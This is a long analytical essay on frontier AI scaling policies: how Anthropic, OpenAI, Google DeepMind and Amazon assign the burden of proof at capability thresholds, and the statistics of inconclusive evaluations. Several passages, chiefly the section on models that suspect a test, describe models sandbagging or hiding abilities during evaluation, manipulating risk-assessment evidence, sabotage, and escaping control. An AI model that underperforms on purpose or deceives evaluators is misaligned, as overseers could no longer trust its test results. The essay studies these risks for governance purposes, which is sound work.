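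One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. To rule this out, Anthropic tested whether a model could handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails these easier tasks can't do the researcher's work. But once models pass, the company has to measure the harder ability directly, which is the difficulty Anthropic ran into with Claude Opus 4.6.

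Version 2.0 was less strict than it sounds. Anthropic had to do a full assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, which meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Until then, the default was still to continue unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for more tests.

The standard of proof had no number either. Anthropic had to show that a model was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. In the earlier example, a 2.2% chance of danger remained after a clean test. That would probably count as unlikely, although it was more than twice the highest acceptable risk given the stakes.

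Version 2.0 also turned the old self-replication trigger into a checkpoint that prompted further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not justify the stronger safeguards, and that may well be right. Still, the same revision required the company to prove more about biological weapons and removed the early trigger that Christiano had expected to go off in time.

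### The automated-research threshold since February 2026

Since version 3.0 of the policy, crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause unilaterally. The thresholds still determine what the company plans to do and which arguments it recommends requiring from the whole industry. The most closely watched threshold concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research, because that could bring on every other danger sooner.

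Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, applies the threshold once "we determine that a model could compress two years" of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Without that determination, the model counts as below the threshold. If Anthropic's staff were evenly split, this wording would not require them to treat the model as above it. This reverses the burden of proof that version 2.0 set for this threshold.

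Readers pointed out that the phrase could mean either that AI doubles the rate of progress or that it doubles the productivity of researchers, which is easier. Twice the research effort may produce much less than twice the progress if, for example, the researchers are all waiting for the same computers. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the stricter meaning, the rate of progress, and said this did not significantly change the substance.

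Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has a longer definition of the threshold. The company will consider it met "if we determine that either" its models could fully replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is likely to be connected to automation.

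An acceleration counts if Anthropic sees or expects progress at double the ordinary rate. It compares the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

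Under this definition, if Anthropic is unsure whether progress has doubled, the model stays below the threshold. If progress has doubled but the company is unsure why, the word "plausible" puts the model over the threshold, even if Anthropic also hired more people or bought more chips. A drafter can therefore assign the burden of proof separately for each element of a definition.

### Steady progress does not count

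In the July revision, Anthropic settled a question that had come up in discussion. It said it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was constant or even slowing.

In Anthropic's example, a developer that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year has scaled up ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Now suppose that chips or good ideas become scarce, so that people working alone would manage only a threefold gain a year, and AI tools bring the gain back up to ninefold. Two years at threefold make ninefold, so the tools have doubled the rate compared with what people could have done without them. But the threshold also takes the past rate into account, so the developer, still at its old ninefold pace, is far short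 of the roughly 81-fold gain it would require.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If the gains from AI only make up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect the trend to stay level. A measured trend is also easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define in practice.

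The weakness is that some of the danger depends on how much of the work AI does, not on how fast the work goes. In the same row of its table, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this stage might do much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That could happen while progress looks ordinary. The test of full replacement would catch it only if the models could do everything the research staff does.

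Another threshold in version 3.4 covers part of the gap. It concerns AI systems that the company relies on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It applies as soon as it is "plausible" that such systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so a doubtful case counts as crossing it. For help with ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has gone further and promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, so whether a particular model has crossed the relevant threshold no longer matters much for those safeguards.

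A company can also change the threshold. Version 3.0 set one for AI that could "significantly help" well-supported teams obtain novel weapons with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which lowers the bar. But the model must also be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which probably raises it. An ability may also have no threshold at all. Version 2.0 listed cyberattacks as an ability to keep assessing but set no threshold for them, and the table in version 3.4 has no row for them.

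### OpenAI's screening tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Besides its promise about deploying models that reach High, the company promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both promises depend on which threshold a model has reached, so what the policy allows when nothing has been proved depends on how OpenAI determines that.

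The first step is fairly cautious. The framework covers any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold for which OpenAI has not already prepared safeguards, and each such model goes through automated tests before release. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

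This fits poorly with OpenAI's own view of its tests. Elsewhere, the framework treats any one-time measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. A result below the threshold therefore doesn't show that the model's ability is below it. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account, and the advisory group can order deeper research. But nobody has to make the case that the model is far from the threshold, as Anthropic had to under version 2.0.

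A high score doesn't settle the question either, since the group weighs it against all the other evidence, including doubts about the test. But the framework's wording is a little stricter about high scores. When scores stay low, one option it describes is to find that the model has not crossed the threshold. When they don't, it describes finding that the model has crossed or asking for more evidence, though OpenAI does not present these options as a complete list.

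In August 2026 OpenAI went beyond the text of its framework and chose to apply the "unless" rule. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened security and paused some work on a model called Astra because "we cannot rule out" the Critical level. Eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which went back to 2023. It had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

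OpenAI has since described some stricter practices outside the framework. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, the company said a model must pass a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to public release. A model that has not been reviewed therefore cannot advance. How much this adds depends on how reviewers treat unclear results, and the rewritten framework would be the natural place to specify that, with wording such as "cannot rule out".

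### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind began with an alarm much like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind (2024) said it would apply a plan to reduce the risk "when a model passes our early warning evaluations". These tests are designed to go off while a model is still approaching a capability threshold, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level. A model that set off the alarm would trigger the plan before anyone had shown that it was dangerous.

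The current version is 3.1, from April 2026. Google DeepMind's page *Frontier safety* describes the framework as a way to detect when models attain dangerous capability levels and to have plans ready to mitigate severe risks "when such capability levels are attained". This description gives no rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has attained such a level. However, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and that it makes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

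Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described them as an improvement but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The added levels give the company more occasions to act, but they do not change who bears the burden of proof when it is unsure whether a model has reached one.

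Amazon's trigger, "when evaluations demonstrate", is weaker. It applies only after somebody has designed a test for the ability and the testers have got the model to perform at its best. The word "demonstrate" also sets a high standard of proof, so a result that only raises suspicion would not be enough.

Most of the policies that METR compared also check test results against a threshold to decide whether a model has crossed it, so Amazon's approach is close to the usual one, though stated more bluntly. Companies differ in what they do with results that fall short of a demonstration, and many policies leave this unclear.

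### Do preset tests have to go?

Anthropic gave good reasons for dropping preset tests in 2024. Such tests may miss new risks, or trigger far below the level that matters. The company's best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and the three-month schedule led teams to run tests when they could have been improving them. During the first year, staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones they considered better, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first.

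The objection is that a preset test binds the company at the moment when it most wants to proceed. If the policy sets the line at half the tasks, and a model passes 60% while training continues, any employee can see the breach. Whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold is a matter of opinion, and under version 2.0 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment. Version 1.0 let Anthropic proceed if a test proved too sensitive, but only after revising the policy.

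Both points are about evidence, and a company can update its evidence without changing the burden of proof. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could choose its own tests, but if they did not convince its decision-makers that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. So the fact that tests go out of date does not support the "if we determine" wording of version 3.0. Anthropic's difficulty in defining automated research is a better argument, though a company unsure where a threshold lies could also assume its model has crossed it.

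Placing the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to improve its tests. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous and the test catches 80% of those. Under an "unless" rule with a 1% limit on the chance that a model is dangerous, a clean result is not enough, and the developer must add safeguards even to the models that don't need them. If it improves the test until it catches about 91%, a clean result lowers that chance to 1% and the developer can proceed. Under an "if" rule, improving the test only brings the developer more obligations, because a test that catches half of the dangerous models triggers safeguards 5% of the time and one that catches 80% triggers them 8% of the time.

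A drafter could keep the advantages of both approaches by requiring the developer to treat a model as over the threshold if it sets off any preset test, or if the developer cannot show by the best current methods that the model is far below the threshold. The developer could replace an outdated test only if it published the change before relying on the new test. This rule would produce more false alarms, which are easier to accept when the safeguards are cheap than when the developer has to stop training.

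### The trigger words side by side

The rows for versions 3.0 and 3.4 apply to the automated-research threshold only.

| Policy | Trigger words | Default | Who loses when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | "If an evaluation threshold triggers" | Work continues until a preset test goes off, then training pauses unless the safeguards are ready | Those who suspect danger, until the test goes off; then Anthropic |
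| Anthropic 2.0 (2024) | "unable to make the required showing" | A model due for full testing counts as over the threshold | Anthropic |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | "we determine that a model could compress two years" | The model counts as below the threshold | Those who suspect danger |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | "if we determine that either" | The model counts as below the threshold | Those who suspect danger, except on what caused a doubling |
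| OpenAI version 2 (2025) | "may conclude that the model does not have High or Critical capability" | Release waits for automated tests, and low scores can be enough | Those who suspect danger, unless the advisory group wants more evidence |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | "when such capability levels are attained" | Work continues, with some safeguards applied early | Not stated; the company's own judgement decides |
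| Amazon | "when evaluations demonstrate" | Work continues | Those who suspect danger |

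## What to do when the test results are inconclusive

An "if" rule and an "unless" rule lead to different decisions only when test results are unclear. Unclear results are common, partly because most tests are too small to prove much. Models also approach a capability threshold gradually, so several releases in a row may produce mixed results.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. It may still succeed now and then. A model that succeeded 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row about once in twenty tries, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore say that 100 clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. For n clean trials, the bound r is the solution of

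(1 − r)^n = 0.05,

which comes to about 3/n when r is small.

Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a success. Even that rate may be too high for a model that many people use, because a million attempts would still produce about ten successes. A developer with enough computing power can run an automated test 300,000 times, but the most realistic tests need human volunteers, and it can't run that many trials with them. Anthropic's 2025 trial of whether its models help people plan a biological attack had 8 to 10 participants per group.

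The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what an attacker would do. If a hundred attempts with clumsy instructions fail, the result bounds the success rate only for instructions like those, and a patient attacker may find better ones.

### A test that can't settle the question

Suppose a test checks whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. Suppose also that 10% of models like this one have the ability, and that the test detects it in 70% of those and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest.

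Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. The test raises an alarm on 70 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the others. It gives a clean result for 30 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 30/885, or about 3.4%. After an alarm it is 70/115, or about 61%. What the developer may do next depends on the standard of proof:

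| Rule | After a clean result (3.4%) | After an alarm (61%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 1% | Wait | Wait |
| Go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 50% | Go ahead | Wait |
| Stop only if the chance of danger is above 95% | Go ahead | Go ahead |

The test result changes the decision only in the middle row. The rule p < B/(B + H) gives a 1% limit when the harm is 99 times the gain, and the developer cannot meet that limit whatever the test shows. Under the last rule, which resembles the one Boisjoly described on the Challenger call, the people who want to stop cannot make their case whatever the test shows. In both cases, the burden of proof settles the question.

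A developer can meet the 1% limit with a clean result from a better test, one that catches more than about 91% of dangerous models, or with clean results from several independent tests of the original quality. Two such results lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1.1%, still just above the limit, and a third lowers it to about 0.35%.

But real tests are rarely independent, because the same people write them and tend to overlook the same things. If a quarter of dangerous models have the ability in a form that none of the tests can detect, 25 of the 100 dangerous models will pass every test, along with the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous then never falls below 25/925, or 2.7%, however many tests it passes.

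The 10% starting estimate was also an assumption, and people disagree about it more than about anything else. An alarm would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 12%, and a clean result would lower a worried researcher's from 30% to about 12% as well. If both saw the same result, a single test of this quality would not bring them to agreement.

### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The natural response to an unclear result is to test more. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team sent a message to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They worried that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons.

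Amodei postponed the release. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site retelling Bloomberg's account, reported that Anthropic was then closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and that Amodei called the decision painful. After nearly a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

A week is worth spending if it gives a reliable answer, but the reliability is harder to judge. Anthropic's main measure was uplift, the average score of people who plan an attack with the model's help divided by the average score of people who have only the internet. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post from the time of the release, puts the uplift at about 2.1×. Three months later Anthropic put it at 1.53×, after the consulting firm Deloitte, which graded the plans, had revised its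 marking scheme. Both figures are below 2.8×, the level that Anthropic by then treated as acceptable. But if a new marking scheme can lower the result by about a quarter, we can't use the measure to settle a close case.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The close case came in May 2025, when Anthropic released two models together after assessing whether either had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. It required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and only ASL-2 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

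Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is one that a dangerous model ought to pass, so failing it is evidence that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder and is meant to show that a model has crossed. It usually requires a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were for ruling out. These are six of them, with the lines the company had drawn beforehand:

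| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of attack planning with volunteers | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | The average expert's 22.1% | Over | Over |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
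| Getting a dangerous DNA design past screening | Full success with at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 scored above these thresholds on one virology task, between them on the other, slightly below in the trial, and far below on the weapons questions. It also scored above the threshold on the image questions, but so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, so that result carried little weight.

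The volunteers in the trial had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25%, and the groups using Claude models whose safeguards Anthropic had removed averaged 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error. The result for Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

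The size of the groups supports this reading. Anthropic gives the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points are the spread in scores among about nine people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%. That puts the uplift between about 1.9× and 3.9×, a range that includes the 2.8× line. If the 13 points are the margin of error on the average, the range is even wider.

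The score is also only an indirect measure of the danger. Anthropic wrote that it wasn't sure how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI raised the same doubt about the whole field in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Anthropic added the safeguards to Opus 4 even though it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold. It explained that Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the key tests, so it could not rule out the need for the safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the danger in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* as a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh, who could use the model to build a far more destructive weapon.

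Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the company's duty in two ways. It first states that the policy required the stronger standard for any model that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and later that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". The first description matches the rule in force since version 2.0. The difference matters because a company can withdraw a voluntary precaution whenever it likes, but under the rule it would first have to show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic did reserve the right to remove or adjust the protections, but only if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

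Anthropic was more lenient with Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, between the rule-out and rule-in lines, where Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation. Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as useful to an attacker as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the uplift of 1.70× was well under the line for uplift. But the volunteers had used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model, and Anthropic planned further tests that it did not expect to change its decision. It summed up the virology results by noting that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in line. A company that has to rule out danger should compare the scores with the rule-out line of 50%, which Sonnet 4 exceeded.

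The decision on Sonnet 4 was probably right, but a drafter can remove the ambiguity by stating what happens when a model scores between the upper and lower lines. For example, the model could count as over the threshold until specified further tests, run on the release version, put it below the lower line.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High in biology anyway.

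The evidence was mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the model did no better than its predecessors, but all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models and still fell short of the median among 19 PhD scientists, which was 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four. The earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.
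- Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could compress days of research into minutes. They expected the main beneficiaries to be people with laboratory experience, and noted that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

The threshold concerns novices, and on that question this evidence slightly favours "not yet". Some of the low scores may have come from a fault in the testing. During SecureBio's tests, the model apparently stopped carrying out long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions.

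OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already on the cusp of High. It argued that each new model looks only a little better than the last, but enough small steps will take a model across the threshold. This is a weakness in testing one release at a time. If staff ask each time whether the new model is much more dangerous than the one on the market, they can answer no ten times in a row and end up far past the threshold.

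Two OpenAI staff defended the decision on ChatGPT agent in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). One of them could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to develop a bioweapon, but thought that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing requests that might serve a weapon and passing suspicious ones to experts to review. OpenAI made the same choice for *GPT-5* a few weeks later, in almost the same words. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presents the ChatGPT agent decision as a model for other developers.

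OpenAI's framework leaves unclear cases to the judgement of its advisory group, so the precaution came more from the people applying the framework than from its wording. Different people could have interpreted the same results the opposite way without breaking any commitment.

Other companies may have had fewer inconclusive results to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one trial of this kind, Anthropic's, and "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Under a rule that triggers safeguards only when tests demonstrate danger, a company that skips the most realistic test never has to deal with a borderline result from it.

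### When the models pass the tests

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic wrote in February that it could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. The tests did not support a strong argument that the risk was high either, because answering questions about viruses is not the same as growing one. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

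For biology, Anthropic stopped relying on the distinction. At release, it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the dangerous ability and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Claude Opus 5. This is a sensible way to handle unclear results when the safeguards already exist and take little effort to apply to one more model.

For automated AI research, Anthropic had set scores on a series of benchmark tasks below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model "roughly reached" these scores, so the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic instead based its finding mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on an employee survey.

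According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), sixteen employees took part in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

Five of the sixteen employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Nobody contacted the employees who had given the reassuring answer to ask whether they had misunderstood. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and a heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to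 see" in the next three months.

The answer options limited what the survey could prove. If all sixteen employees had ticked the lowest box without any follow-up, the result would have been enough for a company with a 50% standard but not for one with a 1% standard, because an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a number. Anthropic's policy had required it to show that the model was "unlikely" to reach the threshold, and the survey's lowest option tested only the weakest reading of that word, a chance below 50%.

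Sixteen people is also a small group. Even if they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and had all agreed from the start, by the 3/n rule nearly a fifth of their colleagues could have disagreed.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use only existed because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have helped the company decide whether to release it.

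*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, proposes a simpler rule. If a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that it has the ability or build better tests. This puts the burden of proof on the developer without requiring anything impossible. But the rule leaves out evidence from outside the tests. For example, people who use a model every day may notice that it can't finish a week's work without losing track of the task, even though it passes every test. A company that wants to rely on such evidence can collect it more carefully than Anthropic did.

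Anthropic published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 as a precaution against disputes over whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company had promised to meet the standard its policy would require above the threshold, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective" judgements of ability. This is useful when test results are inconclusive, because the disagreement matters much less once the developer has done the work that crossing the threshold would require.

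Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again has a section on staff survey results, along with examples of where the model fell short of the company's research staff. Version 3.0 of the policy was in force by then. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

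An overall assessment can still count uncertainty against the developer. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the models. Unlike crossing a threshold, moving from "very low" to "low" does not commit the company to a list of required measures.

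### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model does its best when evaluators test it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that recognises a test might refuse a task it would otherwise do, or deliberately answer poorly.

If a model can hide a dangerous ability during testing, a clean result is weakened much more than an alarm. In the worked example, suppose that 30% of the dangerous models hide their ability whenever evaluators test them. The test then catches 49% of dangerous models instead of 70%. The chance of danger after a clean result rises from 3.4% to 5.6%. After an alarm, it falls only from 61% to 52%, because a model that performs a dangerous task has shown that it can. More trials don't help, since a model that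 hides the ability will do so in 300,000 trials as easily as in 100. The 3/n rule then bounds only how often the model succeeds when it thinks it is being watched.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model concealing a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so no amount of behavioural testing can prove the property absent. They accept that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present and are often good enough when less is at stake.

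Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. They cite work in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If detectors worked that well on a model hiding a dangerous ability, a clean result would be much stronger evidence. But the experiments used realistic scenarios that the researchers had set up, and the detectors need access to the model's internals, which outside testers don't normally have. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to close the gap alone.

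Companies do look for deliberate underperformance. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of one check. The company had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors or signs that the tested model had considered either. A researcher then read the flagged transcripts. This check would catch a model that writes down its intention to fail, but could miss one that makes plausible mistakes without revealing that intention.

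As models get better at spotting tests, a clean result should shift a developer's estimate of their risk less. Under an "unless" rule, this makes it harder for the developer to show that a model is safe. Under an "if" rule, the tests will miss more and trigger safeguards less often, so the added risk falls on everyone else.

### Does this answer the critics?

The critics of 2023 expected companies to keep going until somebody proved danger. In 2025, two companies treated their models as dangerous even though nobody had shown that they were. For biological weapons, then, the defenders were right that a scaling policy can require the developer to take precautions when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's case supports them better because its written rule required the precaution.

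The companies gave up little. Both released the models with added safeguards, so the doubt affected how they released them but not whether they did. Anthropic had started preparing its safeguards before Opus 4 was ready, and later wrote that it had been able to apply them at reasonable cost. Among these cases, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was delayed, by a week. Doubt came closest to delaying development itself in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

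An unclear test result is harder to handle when the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic expected to face this problem at its higher safety levels, where it thought one company might be unable to put the necessary measures in place alone. Under its old rule, an inconclusive test in that situation would have meant stopping. Anthropic changed the rule before reaching those levels and cited ambiguous test results as one of its reasons.

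Opus 4.6 is the most awkward case for the defenders. The rule that had applied to Opus 4 was still in force in February 2026, so Anthropic still had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The preset tests no longer supported that, and the survey that replaced them could not have shown that the chance of the model having crossed the threshold was much below 50%. Anthropic met its burden of proof by lowering the standard of proof. On a strict reading, it should have treated the threshold as crossed, as it had for biology. A more charitable reading, which may also be true, is that its researchers worked with the model every day, could see that it was no substitute for a colleague, and turned out to be right.

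Anthropic had also hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. Its own policy required it to add safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But that uncertainty persuaded hardly anyone else, and the company described the result as a weak external case for action across the industry. Governments and rival developers had made no such promise, so anyone who wanted restrictions still had to prove to them that restrictions were needed.

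## What the developer must show before it continues

In most proposals, a developer that has to wait whenever the evidence is unclear can continue if it makes an affirmative case, meaning an argument that the model is safe enough, and that argument holds up. The proposals disagree about how safe the model must be and what evidence could show it.

### A limit set by a regulator

Akash Wasil and Simeon Campos, two of the critics from 2023, proposed an alternative with four co-authors in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). A regulator would list the categories of risk and set a limit for each. The developer would then have to show that the way it builds and releases models keeps every risk below its limit.

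They suggest, for example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. These limits have no unit of time, so the risk can add up. If every model may carry a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe and companies release a hundred models a year, the chance comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year. The American limit on core damage in reactors avoids this because it is a rate per year.

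The developer could offer evidence from the model's behaviour, its internals, its training and the company's operations. For behaviour, Wasil and colleagues suggest "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains the model by giving it feedback and an expert then checks the result. If the model has learned to tell the novice what the novice wants to hear, the training method has failed to prevent deception.

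For model internals, they propose a harder test. Researchers prepare two models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, but one always follows instructions and the other does so only when it thinks somebody is watching. The developer has to tell them apart from their internals. In a stricter version there are a hundred models, and the developer doesn't know how many are deceptive. They conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

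Evidence from training is even more speculative. It would consist of mathematical proofs that a training process, or the code around it, can only produce systems with certain safe properties. Evidence about the company is the most familiar kind. Inspectors could assess whether it can protect its model weights from theft, whether staff take safety concerns seriously, and whether it could shut a system down in an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses the safety culture of nuclear plants through site visits, interviews and staff surveys.

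Evidence such as a clean sandwiching experiment or a good security audit is reassuring, but someone still has to explain why it puts the chance of a biological catastrophe below the limit of 1 in 100,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments set the limits and developers demonstrate safety, and it sets thresholds low where estimates are missing. It accepts that novices' access to knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if almost none of them could use it, but it errs on the side of caution because nobody can reliably estimate how many could.

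### The parts of a safety case

Older industries use a safety case to provide the missing explanation. British nuclear engineering adopted the format in 1965, and other industries took it up after a series of accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, who may use it, for how long, and what the developer is assuming. The objective defines "safe enough", which in their example is a chance below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the developer has met it, and the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers assume the system "is unsafe unless convincing arguments are made to the contrary", so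 a developer that submits nothing may not proceed.

The difference between argument and evidence is easy to miss. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives an example argument that a system cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, so a reader learns the test results but not why they support the claim.

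Buhl and colleagues describe four lines of argument a developer might take:

- The model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even with no safeguards. This is an inability argument.
- The model has the ability, but outside controls stop anyone, including the model, from using it to do harm.
- The model has the ability and could evade the controls, but reliably behaves well.
- Other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, have checked it.

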